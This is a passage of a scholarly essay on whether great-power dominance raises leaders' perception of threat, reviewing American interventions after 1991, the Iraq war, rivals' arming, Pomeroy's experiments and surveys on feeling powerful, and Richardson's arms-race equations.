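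After the Cold War, the United States intervened more often, but not on a larger scale. About 95,000 Americans died in Korea and Vietnam, compared with about 7,000 in all the wars since 1991. An intervention also doesn't show that anyone felt threatened. American troops went to Somalia in 1992 to protect food deliveries, and left after eighteen of them died in a battle in Mogadishu. A government that considered Somalia dangerous would probably have stayed. The Military Intervention Project asks why the United States relied more on force "despite decreased threats", but many of the interventions may have had little to do with threats.

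### No rival to stop it

Kenneth Waltz predicted something like this in 1991, in a passage that Jervis quotes. He wrote that the United States, even with good intentions, would keep acting "in ways that annoy and frighten others" until other states balanced its power. On this account, American leaders intervened because nobody could stop them, whether or not they felt threatened.

The dates of American interventions mostly fit the argument that Soviet decline gave the United States more freedom to use force. Kagan's list of interventions after the Soviet threat receded begins with Panama in December 1989. That case is weak evidence because Soviet power had not stopped the United States from invading Grenada in 1983. The Gulf War of 1991 is better evidence because sending half a million American soldiers to the Gulf ten years earlier would have risked a confrontation between the superpowers.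 In November 1990, the Soviet Union instead voted at the United Nations to authorise force against Iraq, although it had sold Iraq most of its weapons.

But Waltz's argument cannot explain which opportunities American leaders took. The United States stayed out of Rwanda in 1994, although nobody would have stopped it from intervening, and it waited three years before using much force in Bosnia. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz adds that democracies sometimes decide to secure peace by defeating undemocratic states and making them democratic. He quotes Dean Rusk, secretary of state during the Vietnam War, as saying that the United States could not be secure until the whole international environment was "ideologically safe". Rusk held this view when the Soviet Union was strong, so American dominance cannot have created the view, although it made the view easier to act on.

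*Unrest Assured* (Monteiro 2011) puts more emphasis on what weak states do. When there is only one great power, a small state that quarrels with it has no other great power to protect it. The small state has to look after itself, so it tries to change its situation, which is likely to cause conflict with the dominant state. On this account, American leaders who saw more hostility from such countries would have been right. North Korea fits this well. It lost most of its Soviet aid around 1990, China recognised South Korea in 1992, and in 1993 North Korea refused inspectors access to suspected nuclear sites.

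Monteiro also found that the United States had been at war for thirteen of the twenty-two years since the Cold War. But eleven of those years came after September 2001, when it was fighting in Afghanistan, and the other two were 1991 and 1999, the years of the Gulf and Kosovo wars. The war in Afghanistan began because terrorists based there had attacked the United States, which is not the process he describes. His theory also does not easily explain the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Saddam had lacked a protector for more than ten years and had become weaker and less active since 1991.

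### Rogue states and the decision to invade Iraq

American officials in the 1990s sometimes gave smaller dangers higher priority, as Jervis described. In 1991 General Colin Powell, the country's senior military officer, joked that he was running out of villains and was down to Fidel Castro and Kim Il Sung. Two years later James Woolsey, about to become head of the CIA, told senators that the country had killed a dragon but now lived in a jungle full of poisonous snakes, and that the dragon had been easier to keep track of. Officials soon grouped several of these smaller threats together as "rogue states", usually Iraq, Iran, North Korea and Libya.

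The United States had good reasons to worry about the "rogue states". Iraq had invaded two neighbours and used poison gas, and after the Gulf War inspectors discovered a nuclear weapons programme much larger than Western intelligence had suspected. But the label implied that very different governments posed the same kind of danger. The State Department replaced it with "states of concern" in 2000, but George W. Bush's administration brought it back.

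None of this led to an invasion in the 1990s. Congress made the removal of Saddam official policy in 1998, and American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days that December, but neither Clinton nor Bush in his first months planned to invade. Jervis quotes Bush's later remark that his government had been discussing "smart sanctions" before September 2001. He also quotes Donald Rumsfeld, Bush's defence secretary, who said the government had no dramatic new evidence about Iraq's weapons, but the September 11 attacks had made it see the old evidence differently.

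Perceived threat therefore rose sharply when neither Iraq's conduct nor American power had changed much. This looks like misjudgement, and the September 11 attacks explain its timing better than American power does. Jervis had the impression that people who changed their minds about invading Iraq had often not taken terrorism very seriously before. Specialists had expected some kind of attack and changed their views less. In *Neocon Nation*, Kagan (2008) also suggested that Americans were more afraid after the attacks and less willing to tolerate possible threats. This fits well with Wolfers's guess that a nation is especially fearful after losing a long period of safety.

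But the shock of the attacks cannot explain why the government chose to invade Iraq, which had no part in them. Jervis estimated that Al Gore would have invaded Afghanistan but not Iraq if he had won the 2000 election. If he is right, American power and the attacks together were not enough to cause the war.

Comparing Iraq with North Korea gives Kagan's argument some support. By early 2003 North Korea had expelled inspectors, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted a reactor that made plutonium. Iraq had let inspectors back in, and they were finding very little. Jeffrey Record (2003) observed that the Bush administration nevertheless treated North Korea's intentions as relatively benign but came close to assuming that Iraq would use any weapons it had. North Korea could have shelled Seoul within hours, so the United States had less usable military power against it than against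 Iraq.

The same pattern would appear if officials had chosen the easier target first and then described it as the more dangerous one. In September 2002 Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, said the campaign for war had not begun earlier because nobody introduces new products in August. In 2004 a Senate committee found that most of the intelligence agencies' main judgements about Iraqi weapons were either overstated or not supported by the underlying evidence. Snyder's theory that leaders exaggerate threats to sell expansion explains the campaign for war well.

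It explains other things less well. The armed services and arms makers, who gain most from alarm, could not prevent ten years of budget cuts. The army was not eager to invade Iraq, and its chief of staff warned Congress that occupying the country would take several hundred thousand soldiers. Officials also believed much of what they said. American troops crossed the border in protective suits because their commanders expected chemical attacks. French and German intelligence also suspected that Iraq still had some banned weapons, but their governments did not think an invasion was necessary.

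### Fettweis's psychological account

In *Psychology of a Superpower* (2018), Christopher Fettweis argues that leaders sincerely misjudge threats because their country is strong. He draws on experiments in which people who feel powerful become more confident in their own judgement, rely more on stereotypes, and find it harder to see things from another person's point of view. He argues that American leaders developed similar habits after 1991. In his account, they blamed hostility on their enemies' bad character, overlooked how frightening the United States looked to others, and exaggerated dangers in a period when wars between states were unusually rare.

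Some of what officials said fits his account. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, was shocked that France and Germany sometimes seemed to consider American power more dangerous than Saddam. Jervis thought she had forgotten her basic international politics, since a state that dominates the world will make others uneasy however well it behaves. Officials also misjudged Iraq in opposite directions, thinking it would be extremely dangerous to leave Saddam in power but fairly easy to occupy his country. Fear alone should have made them pessimistic about both. Overconfidence and a crude image of the enemy would explain the combination.

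The main problem is again timing, because the United States was about as dominant in 1996 as in 2002, but its leaders were far more alarmed in 2002. Fettweis can answer that the September 11 attacks gave them a threat to misjudge, but then power only made an existing fear worse. It is also unclear whether the leader's power or the country's matters. A French president commands an army and thousands of officials, and probably feels powerful whatever France's position in the world. The psychologists who developed this line of research also at first expected power to make people notice rewards more and threats less. Researchers have since tested the idea with experiments on preventive strikes that vary only the strength of an imaginary country.

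### How rivals armed

In June 2002 Bush told graduating cadets at West Point that the United States would keep "military strengths beyond challenge" and so make arms races pointless. Jervis was sceptical because he thought American superiority would encourage rivals to seek weapons that avoided a direct contest. The invasion of Iraq had made it riskier for a hostile government to pursue nuclear weapons but had also given it more reason to want them, because everyone agrees that they deter invasion. He expected Iran, Syria and North Korea to be cautious for a time but doubted that their caution would last.

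Most countries did not arm against the United States. Germany, France and Japan faced the same American superiority as China and Iran did, but spent small shares of their income on defence. Jervis pointed out that the French did not fear an American attack. American power alone was therefore not enough to start an arms race. The governments that armed against the United States expected it to use its power against them.

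North Korea's nuclear programme predated American dominance, since the reactor that produced its first plutonium started running in 1986. North Korea froze plutonium production under a 1994 agreement with Washington, which collapsed in 2002. In April 2003, as American troops closed in on Baghdad, its foreign ministry said the Iraq war showed that disarming through inspections invites an attack and that only a powerful deterrent could prevent one. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The government had an obvious interest in blaming the United States, but its argument was sensible for a weak and isolated state. American hostility probably made North Korea keener to finish the bomb, though it did not create the programme.

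Libya and Iran at first reacted as Bush had hoped. Libya agreed in December 2003 to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, after years of sanctions and secret talks. American intelligence agencies later judged that Iran had stopped designing a nuclear weapon in the autumn of 2003, mainly because of international pressure and scrutiny. But Iran continued to develop uranium enrichment, which gave it the means to resume work on a weapon later. In 2011 Western aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, which gave other governments a reason not to disarm as he had. Jervis's forecast of short-term caution was right for both countries, and Iran also supports his doubts about the long run.

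China's official military budget grew by ten per cent or more in almost every year from 1990 to 2015. But its economy grew nearly as fast, and by most outside estimates the military's share of national output stayed around two per cent. A frightened government might have raised that share, as the United States did after 1950. American superiority explains what China bought better than it explains how much China spent. Chinese officers studied the Gulf War closely, and in 1993 China adopted a new strategy for local wars fought with advanced technology. In 1996 the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups near Taiwan during a crisis, and China could do little about it. Over the next two decades China bought submarines and developed missiles that could hit American bases and carriers.

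Monteiro argues in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* that a rising state with enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack has little reason to keep building up its forces if the dominant state tolerates its economic growth. If the dominant state tries to contain that growth, Stuenkel (2014) explains in a review, the rising state has a reason to continue. China's nuclear forces fit this theory fairly well. According to the Pentagon, China had about 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by the middle of 2024, an expansion that followed the tariffs and technology restrictions that the United States began imposing in 2018. China's ships and conventional missiles do not fit, because their numbers grew quickly while the United States was welcoming China into the World Trade Organization. Since no outsider has seen the Chinese government's records, the order of events is the main evidence about its motives.

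Russia had too little money to compete in the 1990s. Its nuclear stockpile fell from more than 30,000 warheads in 1990 to fewer than 5,000 by 2018, partly under treaties with the United States. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to build defences against North Korea and other small nuclear powers. Russia responded with new kinds of weapons rather than a larger stockpile. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several, including a gliding warhead and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and described them as an answer to the American withdrawal. At the time the United States had 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, far too few to stop a Russian attack, so any Russian fear must have been about what the United States might build later. Soviet engineers had also begun work on gliding warheads in the 1980s, long before the treaty ended. In a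 nuclear policy review a month before Putin's speech, the United States had cited Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons as a reason to build two new types of its own.

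## Experiments, surveys and documents on the feeling of power

Fettweis could only infer from events that the United States' strength had impaired its leaders' judgement. Researchers can test the idea on a small scale by describing the same danger to many people and varying the strength of the country they imagine leading.

*The Damocles Delusion* (2025), by the political scientist Caleb Pomeroy, reports the fullest set of tests. Pomeroy ran experiments in China and the United States, reanalysed a survey of Russian elites, and used a computer to search American Cold War documents for links between words about strength and words about danger. He concludes from all of them that feeling powerful makes people see more threats, and he thinks these threats are usually imaginary.

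### From advantage to alarm

Pomeroy argues that leaders who believe their state has more military and economic resources than another feel in control, and that people who feel in control rely more on intuition, by which he means gut feelings, emotions, stereotypes and existing beliefs. They can do this because little that happens to them depends on understanding anyone else. In 1993 the psychologist Susan Fiske made the same observation about offices, where employees study the boss who sets their pay, while the boss can get by with a rough idea of each employee.

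The third link is that intuition about foreign countries tends to be suspicious. People more readily attribute a rival's weapons to bad character than to fear, and they are slow to revise their image of an enemy. One of Pomeroy's examples is the first President Bush calling Saddam Hussein another Hitler. He argues that leaders of weak states also see threats, but exaggerate them less because they pay closer attention to new information. He measures exaggeration against what standard theory would predict, and does not claim that intuitive judgement is always worse. A leader may sometimes be wise to err on the side of caution.

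The second link rests on a theory that originally made a different prediction about threats. In 2003 Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed the approach-inhibition theory of power, which most psychologists in this field have since worked from. They argued that having power activates the mental system people use to pursue rewards, and that lacking it activates the system they use to avoid harm. Powerful people should therefore think more automatically, as Pomeroy's argument requires. But they should also notice rewards more and threats less than powerless people do, so a leader who feels strong should be calmer than one who feels weak.

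Pomeroy acknowledges this and replies with later experiments. M. Ena Inesi and her colleagues found that people given power became more cynical about other people's motives. Marlon Mooijman and his colleagues found in nine studies that power made people more distrustful and more willing to punish others as a deterrent. These results count against the original prediction, but they come mostly from relationships like that between a boss and a subordinate. A boss has good reason to doubt a subordinate's kindness, because people flatter those who can promote them. The president of a strong country has a less obvious reason to doubt a weak neighbour in the same way.

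Some of the older research has also replicated poorly. In a well-known 2006 experiment, Adam Galinsky and his colleagues asked people to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. Those who had just recalled having power over someone were more likely to draw it so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them, which the researchers took as a failure to see another person's point of view. Many Labs 3, a large replication project published in 2016, repeated the experiment with about 3,000 people and found almost no effect. One failed replication does not discredit the whole field, but it is a reason to want direct evidence about states.

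The third link also doesn't follow automatically from the second, because relying on intuition should increase alarm only if the intuitions are suspicious to begin with. A powerful person who trusts a neighbouring country should trust it too easily. Pomeroy answers that dealings between groups are usually more hostile than dealings between individuals, so most people's intuitions about foreign countries are already suspicious. His experiment in China could test this.

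### The experiments in China and the United States

In July 2021 Pomeroy surveyed 880 adults in Beijing. He asked them to imagine leading a country whose neighbour would have its first nuclear bomb within six months, and told all of them that there was a 10 per cent chance the neighbour would eventually use its bombs against them. He told half that their country was much more powerful than the neighbour and that an attack on its nuclear sites had a 90 per cent chance of stopping the programme. He told the other half that the two countries were similar in power and that an attack had a 10 per cent chance of stopping the programme. Participants then rated the threat from 0 to 10.

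Those leading the stronger country rated the threat 0.25 points higher on average. The standard error was 0.11, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half a point. Judging by that error, the effect is about 0.15 of a standard deviation. If you picked a person at random from each group, the one leading the stronger country would see more threat about 54 times in 100. Men rated the threat 0.55 points lower than women, a gap more than twice as large.

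The direction still matters, because anyone who expects strength to reassure people would have predicted a lower rating. Participants also supported an attack more when they were strong, by 0.26 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which is a surprisingly small increase given that the attack was nine times as likely to work.

Before the scenario, Pomeroy asked the Beijing participants how far they agreed that other countries often have aggressive intentions towards China. If powerful people rely on what they already believe, this answer should predict perceived threat more strongly among those leading the stronger country. Pomeroy reports that it did, citing a positive interaction of 1.95 between power and prior belief. But the full results in Pomeroy's *Supplementary Appendix* (2024) are hard to reconcile with that interpretation. In the group with equal power, people with higher scores on the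 belief question saw *less* threat, by about 3.03 points from one end of the scale to the other. In the powerful group, people with higher scores also saw less threat, but the gap was only 1.08 points (3.03 minus 1.95).

The odd direction may arise because higher scores in the data stood for disagreement. In that case, power increased alarm most among the people who had been least suspicious. Under either coding, prior beliefs made less difference to the powerful group's threat ratings, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Prior beliefs also made less difference to that group's support for an attack, with the gap shrinking from 2.56 points to 0.39 and changing direction. The experiment therefore supports the claim that power raises perceived threat more strongly than it supports Pomeroy's explanation.

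In May 2024 Pomeroy ran a longer version with 1,434 Americans, this time in three groups. Their countries were much more powerful than the neighbour, similar in power or much less powerful, with a 90, 10 or 5 per cent chance respectively of a successful attack. The chance of being attacked was again 10 per cent for everyone. To keep participants from guessing at other facts, he also told them that the neighbour was not an ally, a democracy or a major trading partner, and that it was half as wealthy as their own country.

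The table below gives the results of these two experiments and two others. Each number is the difference in points between the two groups compared.

| Participants | Groups compared | Question | Scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 880 adults in Beijing, 2021 | Much stronger or equal | Threat from neighbour | 0 to 10 | 0.25 |
| | | Support for attack | 0 to 10 | 0.26 |
| 1,434 Americans, 2024 | Much stronger or much weaker | Neighbour has aggressive intentions | 7 points | 0.24 |
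| | | Other countries will build bombs too | 7 points | 0.15 |
| | | Support for attack | 10 points | 1.21 |
| 984 Americans, 2023 | Under time pressure or not | China is a serious threat | 7 points | 0.23 |
| | | China has aggressive intentions | 7 points | 0.18 |
| 269 Americans, 2021 | Told US power had risen or fallen | US faces many security threats | 7 points | 0.33 |

The description made Americans leading the much stronger country feel more in control. They scored 1.32 points higher than those leading the weak country when asked whether their country had a great deal of control and influence over the neighbour. They also saw somewhat more hostility, but their support for attacking rose far more, by roughly 0.46 of a standard deviation compared with 0.2 for perceived aggressive intentions. Gilpin's argument that action becomes easier as a state grows would explain most of this difference.

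The Chinese experiment compared strong countries with equal ones, and the closest American comparison shows a smaller effect. In the American data, participants whose country was equal to its neighbour scored 0.08 points higher on aggressive intentions than those whose country was weaker, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The strong group therefore scored only about 0.16 points higher than the equal group on a seven-point scale. For the belief that other countries would build bombs too, the difference was about 0.07.

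The journal that published *The Damocles Delusion* issued a one-page erratum by Pomeroy on 22 May 2025. A year later, the main coefficients in the online article were the same as before the erratum.

### What else the scenario changed

Pomeroy gave the stronger country both more power in general and a high chance of solving this particular problem by force. His reason for combining them is that many theorists define relative power as the chance of winning a fight. But this means the results cannot separate the effect of feeling powerful from the effect of a practical judgement about one military operation. A participant with a 90 per cent chance of success may take the danger more seriously because something can be done about it, which is how Kagan explains Americans' worry about Iraq.

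The American results are tentative evidence that the odds of success explain much of the effect of relative power on support for an attack. Moving from a weak country to an equal one raised the chance of success by only five percentage points and support by 0.35 points. Moving from an equal country to a strong one raised the chance by eighty percentage points and support by a further 0.86 points. This isn't conclusive, because participants' sense of control also rose more at the second step. An experiment could settle the matter by describing some strong countries whose attack would probably fail, perhaps because the sites are deep underground, and some weak ones whose attack would probably succeed.

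Participants may also have drawn different conclusions about the neighbour's motives. Changing one fact in a story can lead people to assume that other facts have changed too, which survey researchers call a problem of information equivalence. If a much weaker neighbour starts building a bomb although you could almost certainly destroy its facilities, you might reasonably conclude that it is reckless or that the weapon is meant for you. A neighbour that is already much stronger than you has less need of a bomb to threaten you, so its programme may be aimed at somebody else. These inferences would make the strong group see more hostility even if its members thought just as carefully.

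The weak group also read a strange scenario, in which their neighbour was half as wealthy as their own country but much more powerful. Such pairs of countries exist, but some participants may have discounted one of the two statements.

To test for intuition, Pomeroy also asked the Americans whether it would be better to take "risky military action now" than to face possible losses later, whether the situation was urgent, and how confident they were in their own assessment of the threat. The strong group scored higher on all three questions, by 0.96, 0.37 and 0.45 points. He then combined the answers into one measure of intuitive thinking and used mediation analysis to estimate how much of power's effect passes through it. He estimated that intuition accounts for all of power's effect on perceived threat and about three quarters of its effect on support for an attack.

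The first of those questions is a poor measure of intuition. It asks about attacking now, and participants had just read that an attack had either a 90 per cent or a 5 per cent chance of success, so someone who weighed the odds carefully would answer differently in the two cases. The question also resembles the later one about whether to attack, so answers to the two are bound to be correlated.

Pomeroy checked his measures against a standard personality scale, with items such as "I believe in trusting my hunches". People who described themselves as intuitive scored higher on all three questions. However, people who described themselves as careful thinkers also scored higher on confidence, and showed no clear difference on urgency. They scored clearly lower only on the question about risky military action, which is the one most affected by the odds of success.

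The mediation analysis has a more general weakness, which is that Pomeroy assigned power at random but only measured intuition. Anything that raises both the intuition scores and the threat ratings will therefore look like part of the mechanism. For example, a more hawkish participant will favour risky action and assume the worst about the neighbour. Asking about risky action first may have added to the problem, because people who have just endorsed an attack have a reason to describe its target as aggressive.

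The appendix also contains a result that could support the orthodox view. The estimated effect of power through intuition was 0.31 points on aggressive intentions, larger than the total effect of 0.24, which leaves a direct effect of −0.07. Pomeroy notes that material strength by itself may reduce perceived threat, while its psychological effects more than offset that reduction. This interpretation would reconcile his findings with Waltz, but the evidence for it is weak because the direct effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

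Pomeroy tested the third link separately in August 2023 by asking 984 Americans to imagine being president while China held military exercises near Taiwan. Half of them read that a rapid response was necessary and saw a timer counting down from twenty seconds. The hurried group rated the threat from China 0.23 points higher on a seven-point scale. This is better evidence that people see more threat when they judge quickly, because Pomeroy controlled who had to hurry. But telling people that a crisis demands a rapid response also suggests that the crisis is serious. Introducing the timer as an ordinary rule of the survey would have avoided this problem.

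### Experiments that found less fear among the strong

Earlier experiments give a mixed picture. David Rousseau and Rocio Garcia-Retamero (2007) gave people in the United States and Spain different information about the military balance with another country and about how much their own country had in common with it. Participants in the stronger position saw less military threat, as Waltz and Mearsheimer would expect.

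This result and Pomeroy's can both be right. Mearsheimer thinks strength makes a state safer mainly by deterring attack. Pomeroy told every participant that the chance of attack was 10 per cent, however strong their country was. He did this to isolate people's judgement of a fixed danger, but it removed the main way in which strength is supposed to protect a state. Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero let participants infer that a strong country was less likely to be attacked, and the participants seem to have done so. Outside an experiment, a leader whose country grows stronger might exaggerate any given danger a little more while facing fewer dangers. We cannot tell from Pomeroy's design which effect is larger, but the older experiment suggests that the drop in danger can outweigh the exaggeration.

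Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks (2013) wrote the nuclear scenario that Pomeroy adapted. To study why democracies rarely fight each other, they asked Americans and Britons whether to attack a country that was about to build a nuclear bomb. The military balance made no difference to support for an attack. This is evidence against the view that power generally makes people aggressive, but it provides little evidence about fear, because the experiment measured support for an attack. Tomz and Weeks described the military balance without giving odds of success, whereas the Americans whom Pomeroy described as strong had a 90 per cent chance and supported an attack much more. This difference is another reason to suspect that the odds mattered.

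Dustin Tingley (2017) studied rising and declining power and found mixed effects on perceived threat. He designed his experiments around the commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, so a declining state may prefer to fight early. Pomeroy points out that the experiments are therefore an indirect test of how power affects fear.

Pomeroy's own experiment on rising and declining power is the smallest of the four experiments in the table. In January 2021 he told 269 Americans either that many people believed American power had grown substantially over the previous ten years or that many believed it had declined. Those who read about growth agreed more strongly that the United States faces many security threats, by 0.33 points on a seven-point scale (standard error 0.16). This is surprising because the decline version also mentioned that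 other countries' armed forces were getting stronger, which ought to have worried people.

But there was no third group that read nothing about power, so we cannot tell whether news of growth made people more worried or news of decline made them less worried. The question was also about how many threats the United States faces, and a country with more influence abroad has more places where something can go wrong. Someone could agree for that reason without exaggerating any single threat.

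The experiment also provides little evidence about the fear that drove the French in 1919 and Eisenhower in 1953, who had an advantage and expected to lose it. Pomeroy's participants read how American power had changed over the past ten years, and some of those who read about growth may have assumed that it would continue. To test fear of decline, researchers would have to tell participants that their country is ahead today and vary what they expect ten years from now.

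### Russian elites before the invasion of Ukraine

Ordinary people imagining themselves as leaders may not think as real officials do, so Pomeroy turned to a survey of the Russian elite. William Zimmerman, Sharon Werning Rivera and Kirill Kalinin conducted it in Moscow in 2020 through in-person interviews with 245 people. Of these, 105 worked in the executive branch, in the military and security services, or on foreign policy in the legislature. The others came from the media, universities, private business and state companies.

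He measured how powerful each person felt Russia to be by combining answers to three questions. Two were about whether Russia's influence in the world and its military strength had grown since Vladimir Putin became president in 2000. The third was about whether recent foreign policy had helped or harmed Russia's influence. He then compared this measure with three judgements about threats, controlling for factors including party membership, military service and general views about the use of force.

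Members of the elite who thought Russia had become more powerful saw more threat from the United States, NATO expansion and Ukraine. The coefficient was 0.76 for the United States and 0.18 for each of the other two, but these numbers are not on the same scale. The United States question was yes-or-no, and Pomeroy used a logistic regression, which estimates odds. A rise of one unit on the measure of Russian power, roughly one standard deviation, about doubled the odds of calling the United States a threat. That would raise an even chance of saying yes to about 68 per cent. The other two questions used five-point scales, so a one-unit rise in the measure went with an increase of 0.18 points.

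This survey is especially useful because it also asked whether Russia's national interests should mostly be limited to its current territory or extend beyond it. If power causes fear only by widening what a state wants to defend, people who felt Russia was powerful should have been no more fearful than others once Pomeroy controlled for their views on interests. They were still more fearful, so the sense of power and belief in wider interests seem to be separate sources of perceived threat, or at least separate signs of it.

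| Threat | Sense of Russian power | Belief in wider interests |
|---|---|---|
| United States (yes or no, odds) | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| NATO expansion (5 points) | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Ukraine (5 points) | 0.18 | −0.34 |

The result for Ukraine most clearly separates the effect of wider interests from that of felt power. People who wanted Russia's interests to extend further were more likely to fear the United States and NATO, but they considered Ukraine less hostile than others did. Pomeroy concludes that wider interests change *which* countries seem threatening, while a sense of power raises the general level of alarm. He is right that the effect of felt power is more consistent, but it is not stronger. For NATO, believing in wider interests went with a rise of three quarters of a point in perceived threat, about four times the effect of one unit of felt power. The survey gives fairly good support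 to the claim that strong states worry because they have more to protect or want more.

It is unclear why respondents who favoured wider interests considered Ukraine less hostile. The question was about how friendly or hostile Ukraine was towards Russia, not how dangerous it was. Someone who saw Ukraine as naturally part of Russia's sphere might have regarded Ukrainians as friendly people under bad influence and still wanted to control them. That would fit what some Russian leaders said at the time, but it is only a guess about these respondents.

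The survey also cannot show that anyone exaggerated Ukraine's hostility, because it has no independent measure of that hostility. By 2020 Russia had annexed Crimea and had supported a war in eastern Ukraine for six years, so a Russian who called Ukraine hostile was correct. Members of the elite who felt Russia was strong may have judged this hostility more accurately than others did.

Russian power itself did not vary either, because everyone in the survey lived in the same country in the same year. Only their opinions of it differed, and the same source may have shaped both those opinions and their fears. Russian state media had told viewers for years that Putin had restored the country's strength and that the West was trying to weaken it, and anyone who trusted this account would believe both claims. Pomeroy controls for membership in United Russia, the ruling party, but plenty of people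 trusted the official account without joining. Some respondents may also have taken Western hostility as proof that Russia mattered again, in which case their fears raised their opinion of Russian power rather than the reverse.

### Words about strength in American documents

Pomeroy's last study uses *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's published record of American diplomacy. He downloaded 300 volumes covering 1945 to 1988, which contain more than 142 million words of memoranda, cables and minutes. Officials wrote most of these documents for each other, so they had less reason to tailor their words to the public than a president giving a speech.

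This was too much text for anyone to read with one question in mind, so Pomeroy used word embeddings, which represent a word's meaning by the words that appear near it. A computer counts how often each word appears within six words of every other word, then gives each word a position in an abstract space so that words with similar neighbours are close together. "Ship", for example, would be nearer to "boat" than to "treaty". Pomeroy's space has 300 dimensions, so it can capture many kinds of similarity at once.

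Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two words match in this space, with 1 meaning they point exactly the same way and 0 meaning they are unrelated. Pomeroy took a group of words about strength, including "power", "strong" and "capable", and a group about weakness, including "weak" and "unable". He averaged each group with "us", "we" and "our" so that it referred to American strength or weakness. He then calculated how similar each group was to words about a Soviet, Chinese or Vietnamese communist threat, and subtracted the weakness score from the strength score.

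Strength was closer to threat than weakness was in each case, by 0.081 for the Soviet Union, 0.079 for China and 0.061 for the Viet Cong. He rebuilt the model twenty times from random resamples of the documents, and the differences stayed clearly above zero. Words about strength were also closer than words about weakness to "feel", "sense", "impression" and "instinct", which he treats as signs of intuition. When he averaged those words into the strength and weakness groups, the link with threat fell by a little under a third. Adding words about deliberate thought, such as "calculate" and "examine", made hardly any difference in a further version that used words about rising and declining power.

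These figures show that American officials tended to use the vocabulary of strength near the vocabulary of threat. They are much weaker evidence that officials felt threatened when they felt strong, because the method does not capture what a sentence claims. "We are strong, but the Soviets threaten us" and "we must become stronger, because the Soviets threaten us" use nearly the same words, although the second writer feels weak. NSC 68 made the second kind of argument at length. Averaging the word "strong" with "we" does not solve this, because the midpoint between the two words does not pick out the sentences in which Americans called themselves strong.

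Some of the gap that Pomeroy found may also come from how intelligence analysts use the word "capability", which is one of Pomeroy's strength words. Analysts usually assess a threat by asking what the enemy is capable of and what it intends, so an analyst writing about Soviet capabilities will use the word close to "Soviet" and "threat" whatever he thinks of American power. Words such as "unable" have no such role in the standard definition of a threat.

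Words that suggest intuition are also ambiguous. In official correspondence, "we feel that" often just means "we think that", and an official who writes that a plan "makes sense" may have studied it for weeks.

Pomeroy also quotes individual documents. At a National Security Council meeting in March 1970, President Richard Nixon called the United States "the first nation in the world in strength". At the same meeting, David Packard, the deputy secretary of defence, worried that the Soviet SS-9 missile might destroy American missiles and bombers on the ground. But by 1970 the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in the number of land-based long-range missiles, so Packard had reason to worry regardless of any feeling of power.

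The study pools more than forty years of documents, so it cannot show whether officials became more afraid after they began to feel stronger. The order of events in the early Cold War suggests they did not, because alarm rose most after the Soviet atomic test of 1949. Researchers could estimate the relationship year by year and have people read a sample of the passages to check which ones describe American strength.

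### Hawkishness and fear

In an earlier article, *Hawks Become Us* (2024), Pomeroy studied how the sense of power affects people's general attitude to force, using five surveys in the United States, China and Russia and an experiment on the American public. People who felt that their country was stronger than others were more likely to be militant internationalists, who trust force and deterrence to achieve their country's aims. The feeling was also correlated with views on particular questions, from threats in the South China Sea to using nuclear weapons against Iran. According to Pomeroy, it mattered more than personality or moral values, and power made even dovish people hawkish.

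This fits the large increase in support for an attack among Pomeroy's American participants. It also suggests a simpler explanation of the later experiments than the one he gives. If strength makes people think force will work, they will support using it, and may then come to see its targets as more dangerous. Pomeroy argues that the fear comes first. His experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, because participants answered all the questions within a few minutes of learning how strong they were.

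Personality may also explain part of what the surveys found. Rose McDermott, a political psychologist who responded to the article, suggested that narcissism and a drive for dominance may help produce the sense of power. A narcissistic person might overrate his country and also be quick to see enemies, so the two opinions would be correlated even if neither caused the other. The experiments avoid this problem because participants were randomly assigned to feel powerful or not.

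The experiments are the best evidence yet that leaders of a strong state judge the same danger to be greater than leaders of a weaker state would. Power raised perceived threat in samples from two very different countries and did not lower it in any of Pomeroy's studies. But several of the differences are barely statistically significant, one researcher ran all the experiments, and the evidence that intuition causes the effect is weak. The effects are also small, though years of commanding the strongest army in the world might have a larger effect than reading a paragraph about an imaginary country.

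It might also have less effect, because people get used to things, and leaders have advisers and intelligence agencies to correct a first impression. None of these studies followed anyone over time or showed how fear changes as an advantage keeps growing. The American experiment had only three levels of power, and perceived hostility barely differed between the lowest two. This is consistent with either a steady rise too small to detect at the lower end or a jump once a country becomes strong enough to act alone.

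## Arms-race equations when fear depends on relative power

The two sides in an arms race respond to each other for years, so a small effect of power on fear, like the one Pomeroy found, could fade or grow over time. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist, found a way to calculate where these responses would lead. He began writing equations for the causes of war during the First World War and later tested them on military budgets from the years before it.

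### The two alliances, 1909 to 1913

Richardson compared France and Russia with Germany and Austria-Hungary. He left out Britain, so his test does not cover the naval race. The table adds up the national budgets from his book *Arms and Insecurity*, as reproduced in the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*. All figures are in millions of pounds.

| | 1909 | 1910 | 1911 | 1912 | 1913 |
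|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Russia | 115.3 | 119.4 | 127.8 | 145.0 | 166.7 |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary | 83.9 | 85.4 | 87.1 | 93.7 | 122.3 |
| Total | 199.2 | 204.8 | 214.9 | 238.7 | 289.0 |
| Total minus 195 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 44 | 94 |

He assumed that a side arms faster the more arms its rival has, and more slowly the more it already has to pay for. Its grievances also matter. If x stands for the arms of one side and y for those of the other, the two equations are:

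dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side of each equation is the rate at which one rival's arms are growing. In the first equation, k measures how strongly that rival reacts to the other's arms, and a measures the fatigue and expense of keeping up its own. The term g is positive if the rival is dissatisfied and negative if it is content. In the second equation, l, b and h correspond to k, a and g respectively.

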